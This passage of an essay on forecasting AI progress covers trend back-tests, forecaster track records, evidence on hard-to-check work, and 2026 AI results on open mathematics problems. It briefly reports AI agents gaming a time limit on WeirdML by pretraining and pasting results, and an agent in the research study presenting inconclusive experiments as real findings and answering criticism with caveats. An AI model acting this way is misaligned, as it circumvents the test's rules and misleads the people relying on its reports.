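In an earlier forecast, from late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16). From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier rose at almost 16 points a year, near the top of that range. Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028, when it reaches 4.4 units, or roughly 192 on the ECI.

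### How soon a change of pace would show

If the main danger is a change of method, it matters how quickly forecasters would notice one. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data, so they knew when progress had sped up. In a typical simulation, they created 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years, and made ability rise twice as fast from the start of 2027. They gave each model noisy scores on a quarter of the benchmarks. Given only these scores, a program estimated the models' abilities, fitted a line with one bend to them, and reported a speed-up if the later slope was at least a set multiple of the earlier one.

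With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. Detection time depended most on noise and surprisingly little on the size of the speed-up. Raising noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

The program also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported a speed-up in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period its data covered. If a forecaster thinks there is a one in five chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the program catches every real doubling, an alarm should raise that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

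On real data, the same program found the acceleration in spring 2024 but estimated the speed-up at 1.95 times. This was just below the twofold threshold, so the program did not flag the only large change in the data. A threshold of 1.9 would have caught it, but would also have produced more false alarms during periods of steady progress.

### Predicting scores from training compute

Another kind of back-test uses a formula that doesn't include calendar time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute, whatever further training follows. Using thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download, they fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks. The curve marks the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not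 exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, the curve for the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, was at 54%.

One study divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. If the curve still holds, 98% of the new models should fall on or below it. If only 93% do, the coverage error is −5 percentage points, which means newer models exceed the curve more often than predicted.

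The coverage error stayed within 2 points on four of the six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which depend heavily on knowledge, and BBH and MuSR, which test reasoning. The curve for instruction following moved somewhat in the earliest comparison. The limit for mathematics kept rising, so newer models did better than older ones with the same pre-training compute.

The 2-point criterion is lenient on curves that are too high. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so even a curve that is much too high can't be wrong by more than 2 points. A second measure, which also penalises curves for being too high, was stable on the same four benchmarks, so this leniency probably doesn't explain the result. But accounting for compute improved accuracy only a little. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curve's coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

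The tests also extended only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, while a frontier forecast usually concerns models larger than any before them. Zhang and colleagues ran a longer check on 2,400 other models released up to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best of these models on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions again in mathematics.

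Training after the pre-training stage improves performance most in mathematics. Base models scored close to the limit for fully trained models on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH, so better reasoning training could raise MATH scores without more pre-training. A formula based on pre-training compute therefore stayed accurate on MMLU-Pro, where the new methods had the least effect.

Scores can rise even when a curve is stable, because developers can train a model of the same size on much more text, which raises its compute and moves it up the curve. In a separate fit, the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on the MATH problems between the earliest and latest models in the data.

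### The record of human forecasters

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the best-known early forecasting contest in August 2021. Professional forecasters on Hypermind predicted the record scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) graded the first round in *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

The second set of forecasts in the table comes from a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records on other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published the tournament's result for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The third set comes from a survey of 421 people around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their forecasts with results at the end of that year. The last row is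 the scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published and later graded.

| Who forecast, and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August–September 2021 | MATH record, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, August–September 2021 | MMLU record (exam questions), June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
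| Experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Survey, start of 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey, start of 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Survey, start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey, start of 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey, start of 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
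| Survey, start of 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Progress on measurable predictions during 2025 | The scenario's pace | About 65% of that pace |

### The MATH surprise

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when Steinhardt's contest began. Forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025, but it did so three years earlier. On the logistic scale behind the ECI, the actual gain was about four times the predicted gain. Steinhardt had thought the forecasts too optimistic, and someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond AI's abilities.

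He also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record. The group forecast the score for 2026, but the score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its range. Low effort is therefore a poor explanation for the miss.

The size of the error was partly due to chance. Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, came out on the day the first round closed. Had the round closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a record moves in jumps, the same forecast can be too low or too high depending on the date, so one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

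Other results from the period also suggest that forecasters underestimated progress, however. The tournament's superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. It reached 69.6% by June 2023 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). Experts in the tournament did better, perhaps because more of them had heard about Minerva before they answered.

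Scores rose somewhat more slowly than forecasters expected on the fourth benchmark in Steinhardt's contest, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

### When people forecast well

People forecast much better once the new method was public. In July 2022, two weeks after Minerva's release, Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. Forecasters on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but were again much too low on MMLU. Two questions are too few to rank forecasters confidently. Steinhardt also graded his own forecasts, though he had published them and his reasoning in advance.

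Later forecasters could see evidence that forecasters in 2021 could not. A reader of his first post recalled that in 2021 the only published MATH results came from models that did not write out their reasoning or compare several answers. By July 2022 a model had done both. Forecasters in the 2025 survey had a similar advantage. OpenAI announced o3 during the survey period, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified record from 55% to 71.7%. Forecasters who knew this had already seen reasoning training work and mainly had to judge how much more progress it would bring in a year.

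The survey's respondents were not typical. Most came through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected such machines later predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them earlier, which suggests that optimism in a year of fast progress does not alone explain how well the group did.

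The forecasters' largest overestimate, 88% on SWE-bench Verified, may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of roughly 84%. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation in its review, because earlier studies estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty.

The forecasters' largest underestimate was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen of them gave and concluded that many had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on such a test.

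### Why experts come in low and scenarios come in high

A benchmark record reflects the best result from any developer, and it can rise suddenly but can't fall. Forecasters will therefore predict too low a score if they imagine a typical model improving at a typical rate, or if they draw a narrow range around the current trend. Hypermind's software made this worse by limiting how wide some ranges could be.

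Scores on a benchmark can also be low just before they rise steeply. The same reader of Steinhardt's post suggested checking how scores on other benchmarks had changed after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Forecasters still tend to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's forecaster predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would report that year, and by early March the number already looked too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Predictions made in words are more open to interpretation than predicted scores. The same forecaster first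 counted a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal as wrong, then found the case more ambiguous.

A scenario is likely to err in a different way, because one late step can delay all the later ones. In *AI 2027*, each step towards self-improving AI depends on the one before. If five steps each had an 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five would do so is only 33%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development it placed two years ahead would take about three years.

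According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median date of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It would therefore be unfair to treat the scenario as its authors' central forecast. The 65% figure also averages measures of uneven quality. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued for adjusting it, partly because OpenAI had since withdrawn its support for SWE-bench Verified.

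Real-world change was sometimes faster than people expected. AI companies' revenue was about twice what the 2025 survey forecast. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even a forecast that tripled the correct figure, at the top of the growth rates many respondents used, would still have been too low, at $19.2 billion. The same respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

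### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of when AI will reach a general milestone are harder to check because most of the dates are still ahead, so for now we can only track how the forecasts change. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

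The first change was a response partly to new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and partly to METR's enlarged task set, which showed a steeper past trend. Part of the shift therefore reflects a revised measurement, and another revision could move the date back.

Expert panels give much later dates for AGI, a much harder milestone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These experts could be right about 2050 even if they keep underestimating benchmark scores, because high scores may not bring that kind of general competence.

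The same panel makes near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon, which should give it a graded record much sooner. METR may be unable to grade forecasts of 50% horizons beyond the limit of its present tasks, but it can keep measuring the 80% horizon for longer because that horizon is shorter.

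## Whether the gains reach beyond mathematics and programming

People who hold the fourth view accept that AI has improved quickly since 2024, but they think the speed-up is largest on tasks where a program can check the answer and where developers train hardest. Most of the evidence for the speed-up comes from such tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures on which it found faster progress mainly cover mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

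Testing this view means separating the level of AI performance (how well models do now) from its growth (how fast their scores are rising), because a model can be bad at something and still be improving rapidly. The fourth view is about growth, specifically whether it changed in 2024. Most studies of hard-to-check work cover models from only one period, so they measure the level but provide little evidence about growth.

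### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, the fourth of Epoch AI's measures, a single straight line predicted later scores best. The benchmark has 17 machine-learning tasks, six of which are described on the WeirdML website. The rest are secret. In one task, each example is a cloud of 512 points. Some trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the others are noise. The AI model must write a program that learns from 1,000 such examples to name the shape. Other tasks include reassembling a picture from shuffled pieces and predicting the result of a chess game between beginners from its moves.

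The model writes each program without being able to run anything first. The testers run it on one graphics card for up to 120 seconds, then send back the printed output and the accuracy. The model gets five submissions, with feedback after each of the first four, and its best one counts.

Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, which would explain why progress did not speed up. Recent training has concentrated on models that can use tools and try things out. This explanation supports only half of the fourth view. WeirdML is a programming benchmark with automatic scoring, so checkable answers were evidently not enough to produce a detectable speed-up there. If Epoch AI is right, a speed-up depends on how closely a task resembles the ones developers train on.

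WeirdML's later agentic version lifted some of the restrictions by letting models explore the data and test their programs before submitting them. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 76.4% to 87.9%, and GPT-5.5's from 84.9% to 88.3%. The average of the best scores any model has achieved on each task is 92.3%, so Claude closed about 70% of its gap to that level and GPT-5.5 almost half. In some runs the models also got around the time limit by training a program beforehand and pasting the result into their submission, though this seems to have made little difference to the scores.

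The restrictions therefore hold models back, as Epoch AI's explanation requires, but the experiment included only two recent models. Finding out whether progress with tools sped up in 2024 would mean giving the same tools to older models.

The original result is also weak statistically. WeirdML leaves out models from before mid-2023, most of which could not take in enough text to attempt the tasks, so it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Suppose that year contained four record-setting models at equal intervals, with measured scores typically off by 4 points. If the true rate of progress was 7 points a year, the fitted line could easily show anything from −4 to 18 points a year. A later doubling to 14 would be very hard to detect. Three years of similar data would narrow the range to about 4 to 10 and make a doubling obvious.

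### Time horizons in other domains

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) looked for similar trends outside METR's software tasks. It estimated how long people take to complete the tasks in nine existing benchmarks, then used those estimates to calculate each AI model's 50% time horizon.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software and competitive programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
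| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful, because longer videos were hardly more difficult | None |

The time horizon for computer use was short but grew at a normal rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or a little under two years at one doubling every four months. METR also put the lag at about two years. The self-driving horizon grew slowly, and at its rate the same 50-fold gap would take more than nine years to close.

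These estimates are rough. Where only a benchmark's overall score was available, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own software tasks. For one mathematics benchmark, the author timed himself on 28 problems. The self-driving figures come from drivers' reports about one company's cars, and METR thinks that company's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead. The self-driving figures are also weak evidence about language models, which are the subject of the dispute.

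In METR's comparison, AI systems improved about as fast at computer use as at mathematics, which is some evidence that the gains reach beyond mathematics and programming. However, all the benchmarks except self-driving are cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve on them through reinforcement learning. METR warns that the benchmarks' designers may also have chosen subjects in which rapid progress was likely. None of the benchmarks covers the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also did not test whether growth in each domain changed in September 2024.

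METR's time-horizon page still reports similar trends across domains but at very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. According to the page, an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee or contractor could do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee could do.

### Computer use since then

AI systems have continued to improve at using computers. The original OSWorld benchmark consists of simple desktop tasks that take people about two minutes each, and people complete roughly 73% of them. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reported that the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. The record reached 72.6% by the end of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 83.5% in May 2026.

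The same model did far worse on longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the AI has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, checking orders against emails and bank records, and reacting to a new message that arrives midway. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks it failed to finish.

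The models could operate the software but failed because they forgot instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and correcting their errors. These weaknesses would matter in almost any office job, which is a good reason not to treat 83.5% on the older benchmark as near-mastery of computer use.

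OSWorld 2.0 is weak evidence that progress depends on checkable answers, because programs that inspect the final files and accounts award almost 90% of the credit, and an AI judge awards the rest. Developers can therefore build similar tasks and train on them, as they can with software. The first results also cover only models from one period, and later scores may be hard to compare with them. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, uses an August release and only 82 of the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims leading results in computer use, but this does not show how quickly the field is improving.

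### Open-ended research

Research is harder to mark, because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the answers were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

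They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, but it tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the inconclusive results as real findings. It gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious problems during the work, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

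Scores this low are unlikely to result from bias or bad luck alone, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

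The study is good evidence that the AI of mid-2026 could do the checkable parts of a research project much better than the rest. But two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and there is no earlier result to compare them with. A model from 2024 would probably have failed at the engineering. If so, progress on research has been substantial, even though the final verdict would have been the same. A pass-or-fail judgement of a whole project will miss such progress until models are almost good enough to succeed.

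### Predicting scientific advances

One study of less familiar work does include models from before and after reasoning training arrived. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked AI models to predict whether each advance would happen, which approach would work, how to achieve it and when it would appear. The main results use only advances that came after each model's training data ends. The table compares GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, with the much newer GPT-5.4.

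| Task | Reference point | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the advance happen? (yes or no) | 50% by chance | 51.9% | 49.1% |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 25% by chance | 53.0% | 79.2% |
| Propose a method (marked by an AI model) | Maximum 10 | 3.26 | 5.04 |
| Similarity of the proposal to the method that worked | Maximum 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Predict the date | Maximum 1 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
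| Date score from always guessing the average date | Maximum 1 | 0.578 | 0.857 |

The models became much better at recognising a promising approach but no better at judging whether an advance would happen. Their proposals became more detailed and original, but only a little closer to what scientists did. The fourth view predicts this sort of uneven growth.

The comparison has a serious weakness. GPT-5.4's training data ran to August 2025, so it was tested only on advances from the last few months, while GPT-4o was tested on all the advances. Guessing the average date works much better over a few months than over two years, so GPT-5.4's higher date score does not show that it was better at predicting dates.

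The yes-or-no questions may also be unusually hard. For many of them, the researchers slightly altered a real finding and asked whether the altered version would come true. In one pair, the two versions differed in whether drugs that act on an opioid receptor would strengthen and prolong pain relief. A model could understand the field well and still have little basis for choosing between them. People did reach 73% on a sample of questions about AI advances when given the same background evidence as GPT-4o, which got 52.5%. But they answered after many of the events had happened and could have partly remembered some of them, although Wu, Lu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised.

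Even without these problems, comparing two models could show only how much scores rose in total, not whether they began rising faster in September 2024.

### Helping novices in a laboratory

Researchers can also look for broader gains by measuring whether AI helps people do practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. All participants could use the internet, but only half, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models. They worked without human guidance on tasks that included growing cells and copying DNA.

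Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which is far too few to measure a difference. The AI group had a higher success rate in growing cells, 68.8% compared with 55.3%, and its members usually got further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

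These models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but their high scores did not carry over to practical work, where they gave only modest help. This was partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials for copying DNA, and partly because users had trouble getting accurate answers out of them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The trial does not show how much more help mid-2025 models gave than those of a year earlier, and later models may give more.

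### The same code, judged by people

The best way to isolate the effect of automatic checking is to have people and a program mark the same work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this for software repairs by five models, ranging from a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from autumn 2025. Four maintainers of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without being told who had written them, and said whether they would accept each one.

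The maintainers also reviewed human repairs that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as a full score. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the length of task that models complete half the time falls from 50 minutes to 8 when maintainers rather than tests judge the work. If that length doubles every four months, the difference amounts to less than a year of progress.

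METR also estimated that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, as the fourth view predicts, but the uncertainty range includes no difference. The estimate shrinks to 4.1 points when METR uses only models that were the best of their time, and in one of the three projects the maintainers' scores rose faster. METR calls the evidence on growth weak. The data also can't show whether the pace changed, because only one of the five models came out before September 2024.

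The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a fix after a reviewer comments on it. Many rejections were for untidy code, which developers could probably reduce with better instructions. The gap in level may therefore be easier to close than it looks.

### Evidence that the gains are broad

The largest study of hard-to-check work found improvement almost everywhere. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of task that can be done at least partly in writing, taken from a US government list of work tasks. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of the answers. The main measure was the share of answers that a manager would accept without changes.

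Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to 70%. The gains were not confined to mathematics and programming, since newer models improved by similar amounts in most types of job, and on both short and long tasks. The success rate for computing and mathematical jobs was 55.6%, slightly below the average for all jobs.

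Whether this growth was fast depends on how it is measured. From the same data, Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or about 82 days, slightly faster than the 89 days METR found on its own software tasks for models released since 2024. On the tasks Mertens and colleagues used, doubling the length lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a gain of 8 to 10 points a year amounts to four or five doublings. METR's comparison of domains left out benchmarks on which doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%, because length is then too weakly related to difficulty. On Mertens and colleagues' tasks, the increase is about 8%. They prefer the success rates, which show steady but much less dramatic progress.

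Their test left out some of the difficulties of real work and used the conditions in which AI models do best. Every prompt contained all the information the model needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and the model did not have to use files or talk to anyone.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI on longer tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. Professionals compare the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. According to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, GPT-4o won 12.4% of these comparisons, o3 won 34.1%, GPT-5 won 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 won the most, at 47.6%. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that OpenAI's models rose from about 10% to 35% in a year. These results are the best evidence against a strong version of the fourth view, because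 the judges were people, the work was varied and the scores roughly tripled.

Some of that rise may reflect better handling of documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% to 48% of comparisons when it submitted PDFs, spreadsheets or slides, but only 14% when it submitted plain text. Preparing a good spreadsheet is a real skill, but judges can also overrate a document because it looks polished.

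The two studies of office work show different rates of progress. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the gain on GDPval was more than three times the gain in Mertens and colleagues' study, measured on the logistic scale behind the ECI. This makes it difficult to give a single rate of progress for hard-to-check work.

Newer results point to further gains. In February, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) found that, on its own version of GDPval, Claude Opus 4.6 would beat OpenAI's December model about 70% of the time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on another test of long office tasks, which is equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

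The same report shows how a general-knowledge score can rise quickly without much new knowledge. Astra answered only 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its hallucination rate (roughly how often a model answers wrongly when it should admit it doesn't know) fell from 92% to 51%. That improvement is useful, though it can't settle the dispute about hard-to-check work, because factual questions are easy to mark automatically.

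None of these studies shows that AI progress on office work sped up when reasoning models arrived. *GDPval* describes its trend as roughly linear, and most of the data in both main studies come from after September 2024. AI could have been improving broadly at much the same rate before then.

### Measurements that would settle it

Answering this question would require testing several leading models from before September 2024 and several from after it on the same hard-to-check tasks. These should include some tasks that GPT-4 could already do in 2023. Whole research projects or two-hour computer jobs would be unsuitable because all the older models would score near zero, leaving no earlier trend for comparison. Short reports, plans and advice would work better. So would persuasion, which researchers can measure by asking people their opinions before and after they talk with a model.

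People should judge all the models' work in the same period and in random order, without knowing which model produced it. Otherwise their standards might rise as they got used to better AI. The researchers should also give the same models automatically marked tasks of similar difficulty, to check that the expected speed-up appears on those tasks.

Such a study is feasible. Estimating one model's success rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,100 independent judgements, so 12 models would need around 13,000. Mertens and colleagues collected more than four times as many. Getting access to old models is harder, because companies withdraw them. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for instance, could not be tested on WeirdML for this reason.

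If human-graded scores also began to rise faster after September 2024, the speed-up would be general and the ECI would be a reasonable guide to progress in other kinds of work. If only automatically graded scores sped up, forecasters should use a slower rate for everything else. Even a general speed-up would not show whether skills learned in mathematics had spread to other work or developers had trained their models on that work directly. If developers had trained on it directly, future progress in a subject would depend on whether companies chose to train for it, and outsiders would need to know what they were training on.

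## How fast AI is solving problems that no person had solved

One of the main doubts about high benchmark scores is that companies can train their models on similar tasks. Open problems avoid this doubt because a company can't train a model on a solution that nobody has found. During 2026, AI systems solved, or helped people solve, some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. But most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, which are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds.

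### How an open problem differs from a test question

People who write test questions have already solved them, so they know that a solution exists and roughly how much work it takes. Nobody knows either of these things about an open problem. Hundreds of specialists may have failed to solve a fifty-year-old question, or only three people may ever have looked at it. A conjecture may also be false, in which case it has no proof. In rare cases, the usual axioms of mathematics allow neither a proof nor a disproof. This is why AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 did not imply that it would soon make progress in research, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out.

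Marking is harder too, because there is no known answer to compare with. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids this by using problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. But most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement instead. A problem that does ask for an object also can't be solved if the object doesn't exist. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) cites Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems in Open Problems have no solution of the required kind. The alternative is to require a proof in Lean, which lets a solver succeed by either proving or disproving the conjecture.

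### The results of 2026

The table gives the main announcements and how far anyone outside the company had confirmed them by early December.

| Announced | Result | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | Confirmed, with a later proof in Lean |
| 19 July | Levent Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5, finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Confirmed; it can be checked by direct calculation |
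| September | OpenAI claims to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem | Still a claim in the eyes of the institute that offers the prize |
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | Lean code for 127 problems at release; the rest await readers |
| 20 November | Alpöge, working with Claude, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Several independent proof checkers accept it; nobody fully understands it |

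The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős believed that this number could grow only slightly faster than n. The mathematician Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. The Jacobian conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. Checking a counterexample means confirming that the map is of that kind and that it sends two different points to the same place, so an error would have been found quickly.

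The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times (2026). On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treats as a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, is more cautious, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, still refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled.

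The October manuscripts are too varied to judge as a group. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, and a method that lowers the exponent for multiplying large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25. The results on the 127 problems that came with Lean code are the most likely to be correct. Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) put the number of problems with Lean code at about 300 by 18 October, but it is a newspaper column. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs. Three errors among 722 manuscripts would be an excellent record if mathematicians had read them all carefully, but many are over 100 pages long and reading them will take years.

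More claims followed in the last week of November. Anthropic published a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean code that it claims prove Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 conjecture related to the P versus NP problem. OpenAI released nine more papers and Google six, according to The Random Archivist's humorous newsletter *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*. The newsletter is only a lead to these results, not evidence that they are correct.

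### What the checks of the Riemann proof cover

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that his final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including some written by other people in different programming languages.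 Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

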